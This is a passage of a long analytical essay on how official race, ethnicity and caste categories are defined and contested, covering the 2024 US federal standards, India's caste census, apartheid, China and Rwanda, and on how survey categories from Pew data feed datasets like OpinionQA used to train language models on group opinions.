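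Fewer people skipped the new combined question, and OMB's working group found that it caused less confusion. These results are better evidence of its accuracy than the low figure for "Some Other Race," which doesn't by itself prove that the question is more accurate, because people naturally stop using the leftover box when a form adds one they have been asking for. The tests also show that the share of the population that appears to belong to an undefined race can be large or very small, depending on whether a form has one question or two.

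### What the 2024 revision requires

OMB adopted the combined question in March 2024. It reads "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and people may select as many of the seven categories in the table as they like. Selecting only one, such as "Hispanic or Latino", counts as a complete answer. Forms may not suggest that some of the seven are races and others ethnicities, and agencies must treat all seven alike when they publish figures.

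These seven categories are the minimum. By default, agencies must also offer more detailed groups within them, except under "American Indian or Alaska Native", where people write in their own answer. Under "Asian", the boxes are Chinese, Asian Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese, with a space for other groups such as Pakistani or Hmong. Health organisations had argued for this detail because outcomes differ within a broad category. An agency can ask OMB for an exemption if the extra burden or privacy risk outweighs the benefit. It can also ask to use different detailed groups, but these must still combine into the seven categories.

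OMB chose the detailed groups by size, using the 2020 census. It had first proposed giving the Middle Eastern or North African boxes to the two largest Arab nationalities from the Middle East, the two largest from North Africa, and the two largest non-Arab nationalities. That would have given Moroccans a box, but under the size rule Iraqis have one and Moroccans have to write in their answer. OMB used size because small samples give imprecise figures and can make individuals identifiable. But the rule favours groups that earlier censuses counted well.

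OMB also changed the definitions. "American Indian or Alaska Native" had covered only people who maintained a tribal affiliation or community attachment. OMB removed that condition, with the support of the National Congress of American Indians, and included Aztec and Maya among the examples. Someone with Maya ancestry and no tie to a tribe now fits the definition. OMB said the category does not measure tribal enrolment or affect the political status of tribes.

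OMB declined another request, for a way to identify the descendants of people enslaved in the United States, and called for more research. Supporters pointed to differences in income and wealth, and argued that these Americans are ethnically distinct from African immigrants. Opponents, including some civil rights groups, doubted that anyone could verify the answers and feared that a new distinction would make Black Americans harder to count.

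The notice describes all seven categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and says they do not define race biologically or genetically. Nott had wanted the census to prove that races were natural kinds, an idea the government now disclaims. The wording still refers to ancestry, however. Five of the seven definitions mention "the original peoples" of some region, while "Hispanic or Latino" rests on "culture or origin". The categories also may not be used to determine who is eligible for a federal programme. If the categories are constructs, they should be judged by whether they serve their purpose, and one that works for enforcing civil rights law may be a poor guide to what people believe.

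### The Afro-Latino objection

The strongest opposition to the combined question came from critics who predicted that it would undercount Afro-Latinos, people who are both Black and Latino. Under the old format, a Black Dominican answered "yes" to the Hispanic question and was then asked about her race separately. With the combined question, she might tick only "Hispanic or Latino". Some critics also objected that listing "Hispanic" beside "Black" and "White" implies that it is a race.

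The predicted loss did not appear in the 2015 National Content Test. The estimated number of Afro-Latinos did not differ significantly between the two formats, and it was slightly higher when the combined question had detailed checkboxes and write-in fields.

OMB's working group also held cognitive interviews, in which researchers ask people how they understand a question as they answer it. The participants had selected both "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black or African American" during recruitment. When they answered the combined question, about half selected only "Hispanic or Latino".

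These findings are compatible. The content test compared two formats, so it would show no difference if both undercounted Afro-Latinos by a similar amount. That could happen if the old format also missed many of them, say because they chose "Some Other Race" or left the race question blank. The interviews compared people's answers with what the same people had said earlier, which is closer to what the critics were worried about. But interviews of this kind use small, hand-picked groups, so "about half" is not an estimate of the share of Afro-Latinos the census would miss.

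On this evidence, the combined question with detailed boxes probably counts at least as many Afro-Latinos as the old format did. The evidence is weaker for agencies that get permission to use only the seven broad categories. The evidence also doesn't show that either format counts Afro-Latinos well, and OMB made this a research priority.

The problem is hard to fix by wording, as a late test showed. The working group had wanted the instructions to include "Note, you may report more than one group." When researchers tried it, considerably fewer people selected several categories, and OMB left the sentence out.

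### Delay and retreat

The 2024 standards applied immediately to new data collections. For existing ones, OMB gave agencies until September 2025 to submit action plans and until March 2029 to comply. The Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (November 2024) set out plans to introduce the new question in that survey in 2027, ahead of the deadline.

In September 2025, under the new administration, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave agencies another six months for both steps, which moved the final compliance deadline to September 28, 2029, but said the standards remained in effect. On December 5, OMB's chief statistician, Mark Calabria, disclosed that the administration was reviewing the 2024 standards and how OMB had approved them. He said the review was at "the very beginning" and that he had heard a wide range of views, according to NHPR's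 *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories*.

Later that month the Census Bureau was still proposing the new question for 2027, according to The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on Puerto Rico Community Survey and ACS Revisions* (2025). In March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget postponed the action plans by another year, to March 28, 2027, but did not change the 2029 deadline. In May the Bureau dropped the new question from its public notice about the survey without explanation, as The Census Project's *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026) pointed out. In a supporting document, the Bureau wrote that, given the extra year for action plans, it would use the 1997 standards and continue to plan for the new ones.

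That reason is weak, because the extension gave agencies more time to write plans but did not stop agencies that were ready from going ahead. The Census Quality Reinforcement Task Force argued that the delay also takes time the Bureau needs before the 2030 census. Survey results appear in the autumn after the year they cover. If the new question starts in 2028, the first results arrive in September 2029, too late to correct the census form, and if it starts in 2029, they arrive after the census.

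Supporters of the standards see the decision as political. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped write them, told Talking Points Memo (*Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, 2026) that there seemed to be no possible reason for it except the administration's priorities. According to the same article, the Center for Renewing America, a conservative think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, argued in May 2026 that finer racial categories give the government more means to pursue racial targets and to draw congressional districts by race. Neither OMB nor the Bureau answered the outlet's questions, so the link between this argument and the Bureau's decision is an inference.

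Anderson (2026) recalls a precedent in *The latest FRN on the ACS and PRCS*. The 2020 census was expected to use a combined question with a Middle Eastern category, but OMB did not act on the proposal in 2017, when the Bureau had to settle its forms, so the 1997 standards stayed in force. That census produced the figures of 43.5% and 15.1% that later helped justify the 2024 revision.

As of December 2026, the 2024 standards are still official policy, but the country's main yearly survey is set to keep using the 1997 standards. In September, the Census Bureau proposed leaving race and ethnicity off the 2030 census form. According to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026), the bureau has to send Congress the topics for that census by April 1, 2027, four days after the agencies' action plans are due, and the exact questions a year later.

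## Whether official categories describe groups or create them

The 2024 revision of Directive 15 describes its race categories as sociopolitical constructs, but such categories can still describe people who already belonged together. Whether a category describes a group or helped create it matters to anyone who trains a model to match the group's views. A category for a group that already existed measures it more or less accurately. But if the category helped create the group, some of what the model learns is an effect of earlier classification, and the labels that developers choose now might have effects of their own.

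The argument that classification makes groups has four premises:

1. A state fixes a category and a rule for assigning people to it.
2. It attaches rights, money or penalties to the category.
3. People organise around the category and describe themselves by it.
4. Later counts find a group that fits the category.

The argument can fail at an early premise. The 1890 US census counted "octoroons" separately, but the law generally gave them the same standing as other people it classed as Black, and no lasting group formed around the category. The fourth premise also needs care, because when a form makes everyone tick a box, some people will usually end up in each one. A later count therefore supports the argument only if people also use the category when no form requires it.

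### How people respond to being classified

The best-known account of the third premise comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006), a British Academy lecture, describes classified people as "moving targets" because studying them changes them, so earlier findings no longer quite fit. Hacking called this the looping effect. Sometimes a classification produces a kind of person who in a certain sense did not exist before, which he called "making up people".

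In *Capricious kinds*, Laimann (2020) separates the loop into two phases. First, people change their behaviour in response to a classification that applies, or might apply, to them. Experts then revise the classification to fit how those people have changed. Quarks, Hacking's standard contrast, do not react to what physicists call them. Drabek (2010) attributes the difference to people's ability to find out how others classify them and understand what the classification means. For example, patients diagnosed with multiple personality disorder often come to show the traits associated with the diagnosis.

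Much of this literature concerns psychiatry and deviance, but governments classify people too. In *Hacking and human kinds*, Lambert (not the Lambert who writes on RLHF) recalls Hacking's claim that nineteenth-century officials helped to create practices such as the suicide note by obsessively sorting suicides by motive. A research plan at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study, *Making up people* (2013), proposed extending the analysis to race and ethnicity. But evidence about diagnoses doesn't automatically apply to censuses. Hacking (2007) saw "no reason to suppose that we shall ever tell two identical stories" about two instances of making up people.

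### Mistaking a category for a group

In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker warned against groupism, the habit of treating ethnic groups as bounded things that want, fear and act. He pointed out that social scientists rely on the concept of a group everywhere but seldom examine it. A headline about what "the Tutsi" or "the Chewa" want usually reports what a party, a militia or an association wants. Brubaker suggested studying how people use categories, and how organisations build them into routines, without assuming that each category corresponds to a bounded group.

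Solidarity can still develop among the people in a category. Brubaker, in *Beyond identity*, asks how politicians sometimes manage to turn "mere categories into unitary and exclusive groups". On this view, the people in a category may have little to do with each other in one decade and act together in the next. A model that answers in the first person as a typical member obscures this problem, because it reduces a range of opinions to one speaker's.

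In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star treated classification as infrastructure, which people notice mainly when it fails. Every scheme makes some things easy to record and others hard, and the burden falls most heavily on people who don't fit. Bowker and Star used "torque" for the way a person's life gets twisted when it conflicts with an official category.

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) examines the race categories behind a famous dispute in the field. Journalists at ProPublica had used records from Broward County, Florida, to compare how a program called COMPAS scored Black and white defendants' risk of reoffending, and hundreds of papers have since cited their analysis. The county's race categories nearly matched those of the US census, but they included "Hispanic" as a race and had no category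 for Pacific Islanders. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had decided anyone's race.

### Caste in the Indian census

Castes in everyday Indian life are mostly hereditary communities whose members have tended to marry one another. There are thousands of them, and their names and standing vary by region. British officials counted them in every census from 1872 to 1931. Chandramouli (2026), who ran India's census office in 2011, argues in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* that these counts turned fluid identities into rigid categories and made castes compete for status. In 1901 the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, had castes ranked by social precedence, and caste associations petitioned for higher ranks and more prestigious names.

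Those petitions are good evidence for the third premise, since people organised to change an entry in a table. But they do little to show that the census invented caste, because the petitioners already belonged to communities and wanted the state to rank them higher.

Independent India stopped counting most castes in 1951. It kept two categories, Scheduled Castes (communities that others had treated as untouchable) and Scheduled Tribes, and reserved seats and jobs for both. The law limits Scheduled Caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so a person who converts to Christianity loses it, even though their ancestry is the same and their neighbours may well treat them as they did before.

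A third label, Other Backward Classes (OBC), comes closest to a group created by policy. Sharma (2026), in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027*, describes it as a policy and administrative category, though officials have relied heavily on caste to decide who belongs. It includes many communities that otherwise have little in common. A share of government jobs and university places is reserved for people in the category, and people have organised around it. In October 2026, the OBC Federation of India went to the Supreme Court over how the census should count people in the category.

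The dispute concerns India's first full caste count since 1931. A cabinet committee chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi decided to hold it on April 30, 2025, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026). The government published the 40 census questions on August 14, 2026. In *Is Caste Census Only In Name?*, Bhardwaj (2026) reports that question 10 now reads "SC/ST/Caste", whereas the 2011 form asked only about Scheduled Castes (SC) and Scheduled Tribes (ST). The count was scheduled for September 2026 in Ladakh and other snow-bound areas, and for 2027 in the rest of the country.

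Enumerators record answers to the caste question verbatim, without a list of options. India tried this in a separate survey in 2011 and got about 4.6 million different responses, compared with 4,147 castes in the 1931 census. The responses included surnames, clans, occupations and alternative spellings, and the government never released the caste figures. In *Census 2027* (Ranjan, 2026), former chief statistician Pronab Sen says India has over four million castes and sub-castes. That figure looks more like a count of different responses than of groups. Sen would have preferred four broad options: Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe, OBC and others.

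J. K. Bajaj, who served on a government commission on dividing the OBC category, said in an interview with Nair (2026), *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, that the caste names recorded in a census may not match distinct castes. An enumerator may hear Balija as "Balaja" and record a separate caste. Kapu and Telaga may be two names for one caste, though there are also different Kapu groups. Bhandari and Modi can each refer to unrelated communities, depending on the region. Bajaj also says census officials have no legal authority to merge entries once enumerators have recorded them.

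He is probably too pessimistic about AI's ability to handle spelling. A current model with information about the district could match "Balaja" to Balija in most cases. It can't settle whether Kapu and Telaga are one caste, because people may disagree about that even when they have all the facts, and someone needs the authority to decide.

On October 28 the Supreme Court declined to decide on the format, calling it a matter of policy, and left the OBC Federation free to ask the census commissioner for a drop-down list, according to The New Indian Express' *SC declines plea for pre-loaded OBC caste menu in Census 2027* (2026). Two weeks earlier the court had asked the government how it would identify false claims to belong to a backward or scheduled category, according to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks caste verification SOP under Census* (2026). Calling a claim false assumes that something other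 than the person's own answer determines membership.

The opposition Congress party says that Modi wants the count to fail. Yadav (2026), in *जातिगत जनगणना* ("Caste census"), calls support for the open format a conspiracy against the backward castes, whose claims to a fair share depend on usable numbers. Neither has proved intent. But the campaign for a list shows how much the argument has changed since the colonial period. Many people in the official category now want the state to fix its boundaries more firmly.

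### Classification and reclassification under apartheid

Under South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950, officials assigned every resident a race, at first white, Coloured or Native, with later subdivisions. The test for whiteness combined appearance with general acceptance in the community. The law defined "Coloured" as anyone who was neither white nor Native. People's assigned race determined where they could live, whom they could marry and which schools their children attended. Boards heard appeals, and in some years they and other officials reclassified hundreds of people.

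Bowker and Star discuss Sandra Laing, whose parents were both officially white. Her school expelled her in 1966 because she looked Coloured, and officials reclassified her as Coloured. The following year, after a change in the law gave more weight to descent, they reclassified her as white, though neither her ancestry nor her skin had changed. She later lived with a Black man and sought to be classified as Coloured again, because the law forbade a white woman to live with him.

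The case is strong evidence for the first two premises and mixed evidence for the rest. The act clearly made race more consequential and harder to escape. But an organisation in Cape Town had campaigned for Coloured people's rights since 1902, so the act did not create Coloured identity. South Africa repealed the act in 1991, but many people still describe themselves by its categories, and employment law still uses them, now to measure redress. That persistence fits the looping account, but it would also fit an account in which decades of segregated housing and schooling produced a shared identity rather than the label, though the label determined where people could live and go to school.

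### How China arrived at 56 nationalities

China's 1953 census used much the same method as India's current one. It asked people to name their *minzu*, or nationality, and they gave more than 400 names. The new government had promised minorities representation, so it needed a shorter list. Thomas Mullaney's history *Coming to Terms with the Nation* (2011) follows the scholars and officials the government sent in 1954 to Yunnan, the province with the most names. In a few months they reduced more than 200 names there to about 25, relying largely on a language classification that a British army officer had published decades earlier.

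According to Mullaney, the team considered both which communities existed and which could plausibly become a nationality with the state's help, and its members then persuaded local leaders to accept the result. So the classifiers themselves expected the third premise to come true. The government recognised the last of the 55 minorities in 1979, bringing the total to 56 nationalities, including the Han majority.

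People later responded to the official categories. The state gave recognised minorities some advantages, including easier university admission and looser limits on births, and in the early 1980s it let people correct their registered nationality. Between the 1982 and 1990 censuses, the number of Manchus rose from about 4.3 million to 9.8 million. Births can't explain that much growth in eight years, so millions of people must have changed their registration.

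This is the best figure in any of the four cases, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. The Manchus had ruled China until 1912, so they were hardly an invention of the 1950s. Many of the new registrants may have hidden Manchu ancestry when it was a liability and declared it when it brought benefits. The incentive changed who was willing to use the category, but the figures can't show whether it changed how those people saw themselves.

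### Identity cards in Rwanda

The words Hutu, Tutsi and Twa are older than colonial rule in Rwanda. They were tied to descent, cattle and power and, increasingly in the late nineteenth century, to who owed forced labour to chiefs. A family could sometimes move from one group to another as its fortunes changed. In the early 1930s Belgian administrators registered the population and issued identity cards that stated each person's group. Children inherited their father's group.

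The Belgians reserved most chiefs' posts and much of the schooling for Tutsi. After the revolution of 1959, Hutu politicians took power, kept the identity cards, and used them to limit Tutsi access to schools and jobs. In 1994, the organisers of the genocide put men at roadblocks, where they checked cards and killed people whose card read "Tutsi". The post-genocide government removed the ethnicity entry from the cards.

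Rwanda's identity cards made permanent a boundary that people had sometimes crossed, and later they made victims easy to find. Killers also went by appearance, sometimes wrongly, and in the countryside they often knew their victims. Without the cards, the killing would have been harder, but we can't know how much harder, or whether the labels would still have mattered by then.

### Two peoples on both sides of a border

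None of the four histories has a comparison case, such as a Rwanda with the same people but no identity cards. The political scientist Daniel Posner found something close to one at the border between Zambia and Malawi, which colonial administrators drew without regard to who lived there. Two peoples, the Chewa and the Tumbuka, each live on both sides of it.

Posner (2004), in *The Political Salience of Cultural Difference*, surveyed people in villages a few miles apart, one Chewa and one Tumbuka on each side of the border between Malawi and Zambia. The cultural differences between the two groups were the same in both countries. For example, Tumbuka parents expect perhaps seven cows when a daughter marries, while Chewa parents are content with one chicken (*Africa's Accidental Borders*, Wilson Quarterly). In Malawi, people attached insults to the differences. Tumbukas called Chewas lazy, and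 Chewas called Tumbukas conceited. In Zambia, the two groups regard each other as allies.

The answers about politics and family differed just as sharply. In Malawi, about six in ten said they would not vote for a presidential candidate from the other group, compared with about two in ten in Zambia. A little over half in Malawi ruled out marrying someone from that group, compared with about a quarter in Zambia.

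Posner attributes the difference to group size. Both peoples are large relative to Malawi's population, so a politician can build a national following on either. In Zambia both are too small for that, so they benefit from combining as easterners against bigger blocs.

The design rules out the simplest alternative, that Chewas and Tumbukas are enemies because their customs differ. It is less good at separating the effect of group size from the countries' other differences. Malawi's first president, Hastings Banda, promoted the Chewa language and pushed Tumbuka out of schools and radio, which could have caused resentment by itself. Posner replies that favouring Chewas made sense as a strategy only because there were so many of them. Nobody can test that reply properly with only one border and two countries.

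The result supports Brubaker, since the same label went with solidarity and hostility in one place and with very little of either in another. But it doesn't show that official categories create groups, because the incentive that mattered came from electoral arithmetic and needed no official category. The result also matters for steering, because a model asked for "the Chewa view" of Tumbuka politicians, with no country named, has no single view to match.

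### What existed before the form

Someone who thinks that categories mostly describe groups can accept nearly all of this history and still object that in India, South Africa and Rwanda, the people, the labels or the hierarchy existed before officials recorded them. Genetic studies indicate that people in India shifted from widespread mixing to marrying within groups roughly two thousand years ago. On this view, the officials who wrote down caste in 1872 were late and crude in recording a system that already affected whom a person could marry and eat with.

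Discrimination doesn't depend on official records. Employers who discriminate go by what they see, and could continue if a government stopped recording race. Shared mistreatment can also create real solidarity, and people who share it may feel dismissed yet again when told that their group is a construct.

India provides a rough test of whether castes depend on being officially counted. The state published no full caste count after 1931, but caste did not fade. Chandramouli writes that it remains central to welfare, affirmative action and political representation. The test is imperfect because the government kept distributing benefits by caste. Still, if castes depended on being counted, some weakening should have been visible after more than eighty years.

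But many official categories have not created groups. Quadroons and octoroons did not become communities, and neither did the millions of Americans in "Some Other Race". A theory that classification creates groups has to explain why it often doesn't. The second premise partly explains this, since those labels had few consequences, but existing organizations and similarities also mattered. OBC leaders could build on caste associations, and the Chinese scholars looked for communities that were already similar.

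In *The roots of intense ethnic conflict may not in fact be ethnic*, Ruane and Todd criticise accounts that explain ethnic conflict by deep quasi-family feeling. They are equally critical of accounts in which ethnic feeling is shallow and groups emerge from the interplay of categories and political entrepreneurs. The paper's full title also mentions path dependence, the way earlier arrangements constrain later ones, which describes the four cases better than either kind of account. The states mostly chose among existing differences, then made some of them much harder to leave behind by fixing a boundary and attaching consequences to it.

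### Race as several measurements

Part of the disagreement disappears once "race" no longer refers to a single quantity. Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth that separates what researchers can measure:

| What it is | How researchers measure it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The identity a person would state freely | Open-ended question | Attitudes, voting, social networks |
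| The box a person ticks | Question with fixed options | Population change, illness rates |
| The race others see | An interviewer's judgment | Discrimination, segregation, criminal justice |
| The race a person thinks others see | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, inequality |

The race recorded in a police file may be the person's own answer, an officer's impression or a copy from another document. Hanna and colleagues note that one person's race can differ between records in a single jurisdiction. In health research, how people identify themselves sometimes differs from the category on their medical records or death certificates.

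Sandra Laing's parents considered her white, her school considered her Coloured, and the official register listed her first as white and then as Coloured. The official category determined which school would take her and eventually which label she wanted, but it did not create her appearance or her classmates' reaction to it.

The case that categories describe something real is strongest for appearance and for how others see a person, which can precede any form, while the case that they create groups is strongest for the boxes people tick, since a form supplies the options, and plausible for freely stated identity. These measurements also affect each other. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which self-identified race changed with people's arrest records and class position. This small looping effect, observed in individuals, supports the third premise better than the broad histories do,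 although an arrest changes much more in a person's life than their label.

The table also shows a mismatch in pluralistic alignment. A model that answers by group is supposed to reproduce the group's attitudes, and the measure of identity that suits attitudes is the one people state freely, but survey data usually record only which box they ticked. A person who thinks of herself as Hmong but ticks "Asian" because the form offers nothing closer is counted as evidence of what Asian people think.

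### Which premises hold for a language model

The first premise holds for any model whose answers depend on group labels, with developers or survey organisations taking the state's role. A widely used model could apply one decision, such as putting widowed and divorced people in one category, in many countries.

The second holds only in some cases. A chatbot that can answer as a young Hindu woman doesn't change how many seats, jobs or university places young Hindu women get. But if a ministry or company uses simulated group answers instead of a survey to decide which services to fund, the label affects what people receive, even if they never use the model. How often institutions do this, and how much the simulated answers change their decisions, has yet to be measured.

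The third premise lacks direct evidence. Drabek's version of looping requires people to know about the classification. If a model simulates a Tumbuka farmer's opinions for a researcher in another country, the farmer doesn't know about it and has nothing to react to. But a user who asks a model how people like her see an issue reads the answer, and may take it as information about her own group. Post-trained models give a narrower range of answers than real people, so any influence of this kind would probably push group members toward a more uniform view. However, the fact that a model gives stereotyped answers doesn't show that its readers become more like the stereotype.

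The fourth premise could come true without the third. If model-written text or simulated respondents enter the data for the next model, those data will show the expected pattern of group opinion even though no person has changed. Census takers in India and China, by contrast, had to ask people again.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could assign some people to a chatbot that labels views by group and others to one that presents the same views without labels. After several months, they could ask everyone an open-ended question about identity and compare how much opinion varies within each group under the two conditions. A difference would be evidence for the third premise. If there were no difference but new data still showed sharper groups, the process that produced the data would more likely be the cause.

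## How survey categories become training data

Developers who want a model to answer as a group usually take both the answers and the group categories from a survey that somebody else ran. For example, the OpinionQA dataset takes its answers and categories from Pew Research Center surveys, and researchers used it to tune models in 2026.

To follow the process, take an invented respondent, Mona, a 68-year-old widow in Michigan with a two-year degree and a household income of $45,000. Her parents came from Lebanon. She calls herself an independent and leans toward neither party. In July 2021 Pew asks her whether a decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion is good or bad for society, and she chooses "somewhat bad".

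### Pew's sample and its race question

Mona could not have volunteered for Pew's American Trends Panel. *Methodology* (Tian, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) explains that Pew draws addresses at random from a Postal Service list, writes to each household and asks the adult with the next birthday to join. The list covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew interviews people in English and Spanish, and excludes those in institutions such as prisons. In a June 2025 survey, 58% of sampled panel members responded, but the rate falls to 2% after counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out.

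Weighting corrects some of this. Each respondent starts with a weight based on their chance of entering the panel. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known population figures, and trims the most extreme weights. Mona's answers may count for more or less than one person's, depending partly on how many people like her replied. For race, Pew mostly uses the federal government's definitions to decide who is like her.

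Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 150 Annual Profile Survey* (2025), which went to panel members in July and August 2024, first asks whether they are of Hispanic, Latino or Spanish origin. It then asks "What is your race or origin?" and lets them tick any of six boxes that apply. Apart from small differences in wording, five of the boxes match the races in the 1997 version of Directive 15, published in the Federal Register as *Standards for Maintaining, Collecting, and Presenting Federal Data on Race and Ethnicity* (1997). That version also puts the Hispanic question first, but it has no "other" race. Pew's sixth box, "Some other race or origin", resembles the catch-all category on the census form.

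Pew had adopted none of the main changes from the 2024 revision. It kept the Hispanic question separate, had no Middle Eastern or North African box, and asked only Hispanic and Asian respondents a follow-up question about detailed origins. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 174* (2026), the questionnaire for June 2025, has the same two questions and the same six boxes.

Directive 15 does not bind private pollsters, but Pew Research Center's *Race and ethnicity* (2024) gives three reasons for staying close to the census categories. Federal law and reporting use them, the Census Bureau tests its questions with great care, and Pew can weight its sample to census figures only if its questions are comparable to those in the census.

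The last reason makes Pew depend on the Bureau's timetable. *Understanding the 2024 OMB Updates to Race and Ethnicity Standards* (English, Marlar and colleagues, 2025), a guide for members of the American pollsters' association, recommends that surveys use the same race questions as the source of their population figures. It projected that the first figures from the new question would come in autumn 2028, but the Bureau has since dropped its plan to start asking it in 2027.

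Pew also decides which answers make someone a member of a group. In its 2022–23 survey of Asian Americans, Pew analysed as Taiwanese only the 126 people who gave Taiwanese as their sole ethnicity. Also counting people who answered both Taiwanese and Chinese, were born in Taiwan, or had a parent born there would have raised the number to 317.

Mona can tick "White", which under the 1997 definition includes people with origins in the Middle East, or tick the last box and write "Lebanese". Pew removes written answers from its public files to protect panel members' privacy, so people who download the data will not see that word. Pew also replaces details such as year of birth with broad bands, which later users can merge but not split.

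### OpinionQA's 60 groups

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from 15 Pew surveys that ran between 2017 and 2021. It lets researchers compare a model's answers with those of Americans as a whole or of a particular group. For a question *q* and a group *G*, the human answer shares are

$$D_G(q) = \sum_{h \in G} w_h \, F(h, q)$$

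where *F(h, q)* records the option that person *h* chose and *w_h* is that person's survey weight, rescaled so that the weights within the group add up to one. If Mona's weight among widowed people is 0.002, she adds 0.2 percentage points to their figure for "somewhat bad".

The groups come from twelve attributes: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, religious attendance, party, income and political ideology. Santurkar and colleagues count 60 groups, though the options they list add up to 61. No group combines two attributes, so Mona belongs to twelve groups and is counted separately as a widow, a Midwesterner and a person aged 65 or over.

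For race, OpinionQA pairs Pew's question "What is your race or origin?" with the options White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Other. On Pew's 2024 form, "Hispanic" is not an answer to that question, but "American Indian or Alaska Native" is. Pew's data files usually include a variable that merges the race question with a separate one about Hispanic origin, so the five-way grouping was probably Pew's work. The mismatch matters because one of OpinionQA's methods for steering a model shows it a demographic question with the group's answer filled in. For race, that question and its options differ from anything on the 2024 form.

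Santurkar and colleagues argue for using polls. Experts choose the topics and test the wording, questions with fixed options are easy to put to a model, and the answers come with information about who gave them. These reasons support polls as a source of data more than they support any of the twelve attributes. Santurkar and colleagues also describe OpinionQA as a probe for finding failures, and warn against treating it as a benchmark to be "indiscriminately optimized".

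### From 60 groups to 13

OpinionQA has since become training material. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Haokai Zhao and five colleagues trained four small open models on its answers to find out what else changes when a model learns a group's opinions. They kept five attributes and merged many of the options:

| Attribute | Options in OpinionQA | Groups used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Republican, Democrat, independent, something else | Democrat, Republican (each including people who lean that way) |
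| Sex | Male, female | Male, female |
| Education | Six levels | High school or less, some college, college or above |
| Household income | Five bands | Under $30,000; $30,000 to $75,000; $75,000 or more |
| Marital status | Married, living with a partner, divorced, separated, widowed, never married | Married or partnered, previously married, never married |

Mona leans toward neither party, so the researchers drop her from the political groups. They exclude a person only from attributes for which the answer is missing or unlisted, so she still counts as female, middle-income, a person with some college education and previously married.

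The study uses the label "gender" for a variable that OpinionQA describes as sex assigned at birth. If a trans woman answered that question as OpinionQA words it, her survey responses would become training data for the male group. The researchers acknowledge that the data offer no third option and that their 13 groups hide people who fit none of them.

They explain that they chose the attributes so that every group would have enough respondents for a stable most common answer. That is a fair reason for combining widowed and divorced people, but it does not explain why age is missing, because Americans aged 65 and over outnumber divorced, separated and widowed people combined. Race, religion, religious attendance, region, citizenship and ideology are also missing.

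Using OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues reported that every model they tested represented some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. The newer study does not treat any of these three as a separate group, so it cannot show whether training on their answers would make models represent them better.

### From a group to one answer

A question counts for a group only if more than 30 of its members answered it. That minimum is low when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of a group prefer one of two options, the other option would still get a majority in about 29% of random samples of 31 members, and in about 11% of samples of 151.

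The rule removed very few questions. Every group kept at least 260 of the 265 questions that the researchers set aside for testing. Married or partnered people lost the most. That group is large, so the most likely explanation is that Pew asks some questions only of single people.

The researchers next used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to rewrite each survey question as a casual message to a chatbot and to write replies arguing for each option. They instructed it not to hedge or present both sides. After a model acting as a judge sorted the replies, the researchers threw out refusals and hedges. They also dropped any question that had no replies left for one of its options, which reduced the total from 1,506 to 1,330. (OpinionQA's stated total is 1,498, but its counts for the 15 surveys add up to 1,506.) Replies for an option like "neither good nor bad" are at risk of being thrown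 out, since a faithful statement of that option sounds like a hedge.

The last step reduces each group to its most common answer. In every training pair, the preferred reply argues for that answer and the rejected reply argues for a different one. Suppose previously married people answered Mona's question like this:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Very good for society | 10% |
| Somewhat good | 34% |
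| Neither | 6% |
| Somewhat bad | 26% |
| Very bad | 24% |

The model is trained to argue that the decline of organized religion is somewhat good, although half the group think it is bad. Mona's answer appears only among the rejected replies. If Pew had offered only "good", "neither" and "bad", "bad" would have won by 50% to 44% without anyone changing their mind. The number of answer options in a survey can therefore change which view a group's model is trained to argue for.

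The researchers justify using a single answer by saying that a chat assistant takes one stance per conversation. They point out that steerable pluralism does not require a model to reproduce disagreement within a group, and they concede that their method discards that disagreement. Their defense is reasonable, but a model could also take one stance by arguing for the side of the scale that most members chose, and Mona's group would then get the opposite model.

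Another filter makes the groups look further apart than they are. The researchers trained on a question only if the groups being compared did not all have the same most common answer, because a model cannot learn what distinguishes the groups from answers they share. Of 1,065 training questions, this kept 939 for the two political groups but only 450 for men and women. A model trained on women's answers is therefore not trained on the other 615 questions, where men and women gave the same top answer. A question may also pass the filter because of a trivial difference, such as 51% of women and 49% of men choosing the same option.

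The researchers suggest a useful check for future work, which is to divide respondents at random and train a model on each group's answers. If these models also behaved differently from one another, some of the apparent effect of group identity would come from training on different sets of majority answers.

### Countries, self-descriptions and quotas

GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of survey answers by country, avoids most of these steps by treating each country as one group, whatever its size. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built it from 2,556 questions in Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The dataset gives each country's answer shares but no individual records, so nobody can use it alone to compare, say, older and younger Nigerians. It also marks some samples as non-national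 because the pollster did not cover the whole country. A developer who overlooks that note would train a model on the views of part of a country as if they represented all of it.

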